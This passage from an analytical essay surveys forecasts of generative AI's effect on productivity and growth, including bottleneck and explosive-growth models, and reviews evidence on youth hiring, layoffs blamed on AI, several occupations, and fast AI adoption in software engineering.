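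Economists can disagree about exposure even when they use the same data. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that 40 percent of GDP is exposed. Arnon and Acemoglu both started from a dataset that sorts tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. In one category, AI could do 50 to 90 percent of each task, and the dataset's creators gave that category a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean 50 percent and left out the whole category. Arnon counts these tasks as 70 percent exposed, which is one of the two main reasons his figure is double Acemoglu's.

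Arnon also adds a factor for adoption, so the gain in any year is the long-run gain times the share of profitable uses that firms have taken up. He bases the timing on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, each of which reached 40 to 50 percent of workers in its first decade and then spread much more slowly. In his projection, AI's contribution to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, and then declines. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The economy is permanently larger, but once adoption is complete it grows hardly any faster than before.

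Goldman Sachs's forecasts for AI depend heavily on when the technology is widely adopted. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) records that in 2023 the bank expected AI to add about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. If AI saves 27 percent of the labour on each task it assists, it would have to assist with roughly 56 percent of all work to produce that total gain of about 15 percent. But the ten years begin only after widespread adoption. In October 2023, Goldman forecast that AI would add 0.1 points to American growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023).

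*Forecasts of AI growth extended* also includes a projection by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers, who earn about 60 percent of all wages, 30 percent more productive. That raises output by 18 percent over ten years. In their most optimistic version, these workers also speed up innovation, which adds another percentage point to growth every year, and output nearly doubles in 20 years.

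*Miracle or Myth?*, by three economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Their model also counts the benefit to an industry when its suppliers become cheaper. A later version raised the range to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to its abstract, as quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, estimated that AI would add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade (cited in Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*).

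| Forecast | Share of work affected | Saving or gain on that work | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% of total cost | 0.07 points of TFP |
| Arnon | 9%, rising to 15% | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 0.2 points of TFP at the peak |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, later version | Varies by scenario | From studies of individual tasks | 0.3–0.9 points of TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 23% of total cost | 0.68 points of TFP |
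| Goldman Sachs, after widespread adoption | About 56%, if AI saves 27% of labour | 27% of labour cost (assumed here) | 1.5 points of labour productivity |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% | 30% more output per worker | 1.7 points of labour productivity |

Labour productivity, or output per hour, rises more than TFP because firms add equipment as they grow. If capital keeps pace with output, dividing the TFP gain by labour's share of income gives the gain in output per hour. This converts Acemoglu's estimate of 0.066 points to 0.12, which Haskel and Corrado quote as the lowest of the published projections. The highest, from the consultancy McKinsey, is 3.5 points.

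Estimates based on actual use tend to be higher than Acemoglu's. Anthropic estimated the savings from records of how people use its Claude models, and *AI Economics* (2026) reports that the same kind of formula then gives 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. But people choose to use AI where it helps, so savings in these conversations may be larger than those on the work that firms have yet to hand over.

The economist Jonathan Haskel extrapolates from what firms spend on software, research and data rather than counting tasks. He expects AI to add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*. His method depends on this investment paying off as earlier spending on software did.

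### From hours of use to productivity

Surveys of working hours offer a rough check on the forecasts. People used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and in his World Bank slides Narayanan estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so he is assuming that an hour with AI produces as much as an hour and a quarter without it. This is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, and further gains require people to use AI for more hours or get more out of each one.

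By the second quarter of 2026, American workers were using AI for 6.3 percent of their working hours. At Narayanan's rate, this made labour productivity about 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI, compared with 1.0 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Increased use therefore added about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

A worker who produces 25 percent more per hour needs 20 percent fewer hours for the same output, so the gain in total factor productivity is 6.3 percent × 20 percent × 0.57, or 0.72 percent. If the 25 percent figure is right, the gain within four years of ChatGPT's release is already larger than Acemoglu expected for a whole decade.

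But the 25 percent figure comes mostly from experiments on tasks that suit AI. In ordinary work, people also spend time checking the AI's results, and firms don't necessarily get more output from the time they save. If an insurer's staff finish their reports early, the insurer produces nothing extra until it gives them other work.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

When AI affects a large part of the work, the steps that it leaves alone start to matter more than the ones it improves. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

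1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The term (1 − s) is the time that the unchanged work still takes, and s/k is what remains of the rest.

| Share of work affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If AI does 90 percent of a job ten times faster than people, making it instant would not quite double the speed of the whole job. Extending the instant AI from 90 to 99 percent of the job would then multiply that speed by ten.

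Hulten's theorem is the same formula for small changes. The saving on the affected work is 1 − 1/k, and when the affected share s is small, the formula gives approximately 1 + s × (1 − 1/k). For Acemoglu's numbers, the approximation and the full formula agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point. But when 90 percent of the work is done ten times as fast, the approximation gives a gain of 81 percent, while the full formula gives 426 percent.

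Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls the slow steps weak links, from the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is matrix inversion, a routine calculation in statistics. Computers do it very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

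Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this idea into a model of the whole economy. Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below 1, which means that even if every task but one were in unlimited supply, total output could not exceed the output of that one task.

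The bottleneck formula is the extreme case in which σ is zero and the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. In a model of this kind with σ = 0.5, making a share s of the work free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s)², provided workers can move to the remaining tasks. For 40 percent of the work, the factor is 2.8, compared with 1.67 under the bottleneck formula. For 90 percent, it is 100, compared with 10. An economist can therefore accept that weak links exist and still expect very large gains, depending on σ.

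Jones and Tonetti used the model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at a given task, so the main benefit of automating a task is that it then improves at the machines' rate. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept getting better at the old ones, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. That figure is much less certain than it looks, because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic.

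The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth from about 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 because of "human bottlenecks", according to the description of his May 2026 keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). The extra half point would make the economy 10 percent larger after 20 years than without it, and 22 percent larger after 40.

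Cowen considers such a change enormous, as its effect on the federal budget illustrates. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which American productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the last decade. In 2035 the federal deficit would be 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and the national debt would roughly stop growing relative to the economy. The scenario assumes that people who lose work to AI find other jobs.

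### Models in which growth explodes

Some economic models in which AI automates research as well as ordinary production predict growth far beyond anything in history. Today the number of people limits the amount of research. If AI systems can do research, the income from better technology pays for more of these systems, which then improve the technology further.

In a simplified version, technology A starts at A₀ and grows at the rate g × (A/A₀)^ε. AI research pushes the exponent ε up as technology improves, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas pushes it down. If ε is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If ε is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in a fast takeoff, and A becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g) years. With ε = 0.5, this takes 100 years at an initial growth rate of 2 percent and 20 years at 10 percent. A real economy would run out of energy or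 land before reaching infinite income, but growth could be extraordinarily fast for years before it hit those limits.

Weak links can prevent explosive growth even when AI does most research. A laboratory with a million AI chemists may still have to wait for technicians to run the experiments. Jones and Tonetti cite earlier work by Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, in which explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth becomes explosive only when the last weak links disappear.

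In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In a second, AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

These dates are uncertain, and the draft of 29 March 2026 has a warning on its cover that the numbers may change. Earlier that month, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) had cited the paper as projecting output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks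 automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for.

The weak-link argument alone is not enough to establish that growth will be slow. Someone who expects strong AGI within a few years can accept the whole model, because strong AGI would leave few weak links in cognitive work. Physical work, slow experiments, and rules that require a person would remain as weak links. The forecasts of modest growth depend on people continuing to do many important tasks, either because AI can't do them or because firms and governments don't let it.

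### What economists expect

Economists surveyed from October 2025 to February 2026 forecast modest growth even when they assumed very rapid progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters with excellent records. The economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year, higher than the 1.9 to 2.1 percent that Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives as the range for most official and private institutions.

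The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than humans. Even then, they expected growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050, while the AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 percent. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) adds that in this scenario the economists expected total factor productivity growth to rise from 1 percent in 2025 to 2 percent in 2030 and 2.5 percent in 2050.

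Many of the experts' reasons match those behind the normal technology view, such as the long delay before electricity and computers raised productivity. Some also pointed to an ageing population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how capable AI would become.

The growth forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with the scenario's description. Growth of 3.5 percent would make the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' main forecast. Under the strictest version of the bottleneck formula, AI could produce that gain by making a fifth of all work free, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The share would be somewhat larger if fewer people worked, as the economists expect. If robots could do nearly all industrial work by 2030, something outside the technology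 would have to keep most of them idle for 20 years. The economists were also far from certain, with an 80 percent range for growth in 2050 that ran from 1 to 7 percent.

### Productivity in 2026 and the data-centre boom

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing the rate was only 0.3 percent. But quarterly figures vary widely, and an annual rate of 3.6 percent means that output per hour rose just 0.9 percent within the quarter. Over the year to the third quarter, it rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

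That is 0.3 points above the average of the last decade. The difference happens to match the contribution calculated above from hours of use, but productivity growth varies by much more than this even without AI. Growth was 2.9 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so it slowed by 0.8 points in six months while more people were using AI. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, put growth at about 2 percent in the year to the second quarter, which he considered only slightly above the 2004–2019 trend. These figures fit most of the modest forecasts, but they would be hard to explain if AI were already adding McKinsey's 3.5 points a year.

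Building data centres can also raise these figures before anyone benefits from using AI. Suppose a $30 trillion economy increases its annual spending on data centres from $400 billion to $700 billion and imports half of the extra equipment. The other $150 billion counts as domestic output, so the increase adds half a percentage point to GDP growth that year. If spending stays at $700 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls, it reduces growth.

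This construction also raises labour productivity, because it produces a lot of output with few workers. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from an investment firm, suggests that much of the recent increase is "math" of this kind, since the economy kept growing in 2025 with little or no growth in employment. Once finished, data centres also give workers more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. This raises output per hour even if firms don't combine labour and capital more efficiently.

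TFP has grown much less than labour productivity, and it is the better measure of gains from using AI because it excludes the effect of extra capital. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a period of high productivity growth. The estimate was 57 percent based on labour productivity up to the end of 2025, and 21 percent based on TFP.

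The same gap opened around mid-1996, when labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP while firms were investing heavily in computers. The broader gains became clear only later. When the San Francisco Fed ran its model using only data up to 1997, it couldn't confidently detect the boom that had already begun. An AI boom could likewise be under way for a year or two before it was clear in the TFP figures.

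## What has happened to jobs

Payroll companies and governments count jobs every month, so employment records would probably show AI replacing workers on a large scale before productivity figures did. By late 2026, American records showed no general loss of jobs to AI, but employers had cut back on hiring young people for the kinds of work AI does best.

### What gradual change and sudden replacement predict

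In the normal technology view, AI first changes the tasks within a job. A claims handler writes fewer reports and spends more time on disputed cases. The insurer then needs somewhat fewer handlers for the same number of claims, and it reduces their number by hiring less. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that layoffs are expensive and drive out the people whose knowledge of the organisation makes AI useful, while ordinary turnover reduces staff just as much within a few years. If 15 of a firm's 100 employees leave in a year and it replaces ten of them, its workforce shrinks by 5 percent without dismissals.

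A hiring slowdown affects young workers first, even if employers don't prefer older ones. People aged 22 to 25 leave that age group within four years, so the number employed depends on new hiring. If employers hire a fifth fewer people of that age, about a fifth fewer will be employed four years later, while the number of 45-year-olds at work will hardly have changed.

If AI replaced workers suddenly, layoffs would rise, experienced workers would lose their jobs along with beginners, and total employment in exposed occupations would fall within a few years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports on three levels of disruption that Anthropic has since outlined for the American job market. The one-in-five loss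 would take four years.

### The Stanford payroll study

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published the best-known evidence in August 2025 and have updated it since. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

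*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other three groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs have disappeared.

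Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Young people already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, whereas mass layoffs would have had the opposite effect.

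The gap has widened more slowly than it appears from the published figures. It was 13 percent in the first version of the study and 16 percent in the next, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), but both figures came from a statistical model that accounted for firm-wide changes. The 19 percent figure comes from a simpler comparison. By that measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

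The best clue that AI is involved is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over to it, but was flat or rising where they mostly work through tasks with it. Anthropic draws this distinction by classifying conversations with its Claude models.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. The two results are compatible because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but ends up working in a shop earns less, even if no employer cuts pay. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to such moves into lower-paying sectors.

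### Separating AI from everything else

Occupations exposed to AI have other things in common. Many firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic, and American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may have made beginners harder to train and their jobs easier to send abroad. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates fit that timing better than AI does.

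Researchers try to deal with this by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in some other respect. The table gives the resulting estimates from Brynjolfsson and colleagues for employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from their standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in growth (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
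|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, though the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Controlling for education shrinks the gap considerably, and there are two possible reasons. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case a problem with schooling is being mistaken for an effect of AI. Or AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data are consistent with both explanations, so about half of the gap remains open to dispute.

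Over-hiring is easier to test, because its effects should have ended. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and that gain had disappeared by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their pandemic hiring, the decline would have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Outsourcing abroad can't be the whole explanation either, because the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist.

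A more serious problem is that ADP's clients may not resemble the rest of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, small enough that the true gap could be zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, but disagree on education, health care and public administration. The fall in junior hiring therefore looks real in office work, but the 19 percent figure can't be applied to all young Americans.

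In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August revision, the Stanford researchers add that their estimates allowing for firm-wide changes in hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* raises the simpler objection that unemployment has risen over three years for young people without degrees as well as for young graduates, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. A generally weak job market for beginners would produce that pattern, but it wouldn't explain why exposed jobs did so much worse than others in the payroll data.

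### The rest of the labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption in the economy as a whole, by tracking how workers are distributed across occupations. Its measure is

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₀|,

where sᵢ is occupation i's share of all workers now and sᵢ₀ its share at the start. If 3 percent of the workforce moves from clerical work to nursing, D is 3 percent.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed only slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, and the faster change began before ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that events looked more like AI as normal technology than AI 2027. A later Brookings review found that the pace of change had still not increased.

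This method can't detect much about young workers. They make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among young workers in those groups is therefore at most about 1 percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss when people also change occupation for other reasons.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided some problems of exposure studies by measuring who actually used AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in both between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't, and between workers whose employers encouraged chatbots and those whose employers didn't. Users saved about 3 percent of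 their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. One weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt, so if growing firms adopt first, their growth can hide losses. A survey of workers also misses people who weren't hired, and the data end before agents became common.

A survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues found results similar to those in the Danish records. Executives at more than 80 percent of firms said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

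Results from outside the United States are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. That matches the American pattern. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, which had also occurred in jobs with little exposure.

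The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, and that interest rates and pandemic over-hiring may also have contributed to the shortfall.

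The 1.5 million estimate depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar employment grew about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than before over the seven years since 2019, for any reason, that would account for the whole gap. An earlier essay by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, about five office-based industries was titled *Three Million Missing Jobs*, twice this estimate. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), those industries had been cutting jobs on net for three years, and the decline started long before recent advances in AI. The 700,000 fall is solid evidence of a weak market for office workers, but the 1.5 million can't be taken as a measure of AI's effect.

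### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In March 2025 New York became the first American state to add a checkbox about AI to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. Narayanan and Kapoor learned from the state's labour department that only Nespresso had ticked it by late May 2026. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 people laid off in the period.

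That share, about 0.2 percent, is probably too low. Companies fill in the form themselves and may not want to tell a regulator that software is replacing their staff. The notices also omit jobs that companies never advertised, which account for most of the change in the payroll data.

Companies have an incentive to publicly blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons, a practice known as "AI washing." When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible, but Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap's chief executive also cited AI when the company laid off about 1,000 people in April, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and the cuts included 150 jobs in a single division, augmented reality, rather than targeting jobs exposed to AI across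 the company. In one survey, 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives. Only 2 percent had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of it. They take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. The finding is also a problem for their own view, because someone dismissed by a manager who expects AI to do the work has lost a job because of AI, even if the AI later fails to do it. Expectations spread much faster than working products, so job losses can come before AI is widely adopted. Firms may reverse some of these cuts if they find that they still need the people.

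### Tellers, radiologists and translators

In his keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan used three occupations to argue that cheaper work often creates more demand for workers. Suppose AI makes people k times as productive at a task, the price falls by the same factor, and demand has a price elasticity of ε. The number of workers needed then changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1).

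If productivity doubles, employment rises by 41 percent when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when it is 0.5. Elasticity can fall over time, because people who have enough of something stop buying more when it gets cheaper.

Bank tellers are the standard example. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the average number of tellers in an urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened about 43 percent more of them, which nearly cancelled out the loss. Teller employment held up for decades after the first cash machines. Narayanan's account stops there. Customers then began to bank on their phones, and banks closed branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 550,000 tellers in 2010 and fewer than 400,000 in 2023. In *Introducing*, a Burning Glass Institute newsletter, DiMarzio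 presents research on how banks are replacing tellers with hybrid roles that demand more digital skill, which puts workers without degrees at a disadvantage.

The cash machine automated a task without eliminating the bank teller's job, whereas the phone removed the need to visit a branch. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish automation from obsolescence. Of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator, but others, such as the telegraph operator, became obsolete. The difference hardly matters to the person affected. The teller case does support the idea that adoption is slow.

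Radiology supports Narayanan's view better. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later there are more radiologists than there were then, and they use AI enthusiastically. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that average pay had risen by 48 percent in ten years. One study she cites found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The case shows that good AI needn't shrink a profession, though AI may not be why this one grew, since ageing patients and a shortage of specialists also raised demand.

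Narayanan finds translation the most surprising case, because AI was almost as good as people nearly a decade ago, yet employment has stayed roughly stable. The official figures he relies on combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech and often in person. They also show little about how the work has changed, because a translator who now corrects machine output at a lower rate still counts as employed. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that the United States would have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, more than a third of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and over 40 percent said it had reduced their income.

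### Whether the fall in junior hiring fits

The fall in junior hiring mostly fits gradual change. Employers have hired less instead of dismissing people, experienced workers have kept their jobs, and job totals have changed slowly. White-collar jobs have fallen about 2 percent since April 2023, far less than a 20 percent loss, which would be more than six million jobs by the Burning Glass count. AI may have caused only part of the fall.

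The timing fits the paper's account less well. Narayanan said in July that the last and slowest stage, in which organisations restructure themselves around AI, had not really started. Yet young people's prospects in jobs exposed to AI had already been getting worse for more than three years. Electricity did not raise factories' output much until owners rebuilt them, but a manager can leave a junior post unfilled without reorganising anything. The history of electrification can therefore help predict when the gains from AI will arrive, but it is a poor guide to when particular workers will start to lose out.

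If firms hire fewer beginners now, there will also be fewer experienced workers later. Narayanan expects people to specify and check AI's work, which takes judgement that most people acquire in junior jobs. A firm can save money by leaving the training to its competitors, but if most firms do this, the resulting shortage of experienced workers will not appear until the 2030s.

The ages of the workers affected will help to show whether firms are hiring more slowly or replacing staff they already have. If slow hiring is the cause, the gap should move up through the age groups by about a year each year, since people who were not hired at 24 in 2023 will be 31 in 2030. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, the gap was about 5 points in June 2026, too small to distinguish from zero. If it opened among people in their forties before the end of the decade, ageing could not explain it, and firms would have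 to be replacing existing staff.

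## Software engineering, where adoption was fast

Programmers use AI more heavily than any other large group of workers. According to *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve paper by Crane and Soto (2026), people in computing and mathematical occupations made up 3.4 percent of the American workforce in early 2025, but more than a third of queries to Anthropic's Claude were about such work. Most of the barriers that slow AI adoption in hospitals and law firms are weak in software, so the profession shows how fast work changes when there are few obstacles.

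### Why coding moved first

A computer can check much of a programmer's work. Code with a basic error often won't run, and small programs called tests can find subtler errors within minutes by comparing the code's output with the right answer. AI companies can therefore train models on huge numbers of coding problems without paying people to grade the answers. An agent can also run the tests itself, read the error message and try again.

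A simple inequality shows how much cheap checking is worth. Suppose a task takes a person H minutes by hand, instructing an agent takes I minutes, and checking the result takes C. If the result is right with probability p, and the person does the task by hand whenever it is wrong, delegating saves time on average when

I + C < p × H.

If an hour-long task takes five minutes to explain to an agent and five minutes to check, delegating it is worthwhile once the agent succeeds 17 percent of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes, the agent has to succeed 83 percent of the time. An agent that is right half the time is therefore worth using only with the five-minute check.

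Programmers also need no licence. Their work already exists as text in shared repositories that keep every earlier version, so an agent can read the whole project and a person can undo the agent's mistakes. The people who build coding tools are programmers themselves, so they can notice a fault while using a tool and fix it the same day, whereas a claims handler has to explain the problem to a software supplier.

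### How quickly use grew

AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in spring 2026, with developers reviewing what it generated, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. On the logistic curve, that is a rate r of about 1.5, more than three times the 0.42 estimated from the number of American firms using AI. By January 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all their code, though Fortune (2026) reported much lower shares at many other software companies.

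These percentages don't show how useful the code is or how long people spent on it. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes programmers at Google complaining that the company's AI makes their jobs harder.

Agent use has grown even faster at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of members used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This spending has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. At that rate, $600 a day would become about $2.5 million in a year, so the growth has to slow soon.

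Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model roughly quadrupled use within weeks at a company that doesn't have to buy its models from anyone else. Most firms would hesitate to spend that much, since $600 a day comes to about $150,000 over a working year. The most extreme public case is an OpenAI engineer who ran about 100 agents on his open-source project and used $1.3 million of AI in 30 days, which OpenAI covered (The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*).

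Microsoft is a better guide to how agents spread through a large company. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of its engineers from January to April 2026. Engineers' odds of trying GitHub's Copilot agent in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it. Seniority and years at the company mattered much less. Similar people tend to work together, so the study can't prove that colleagues persuaded one another. The pattern is still what Rogers would have expected from social diffusion, though adoption took months rather than years.

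### Deciding, executing and delivering

In their June 2026 essay on software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI coding changes less than it seems to, because AI has compressed only the middle layer of what they call a "sandwich." The first layer is deciding what to build, the middle is executing the plan by designing and writing the program, and the last is delivering it, which includes testing, fitting it into existing systems and maintaining it. Doing all three requires someone to understand the code and the business well.

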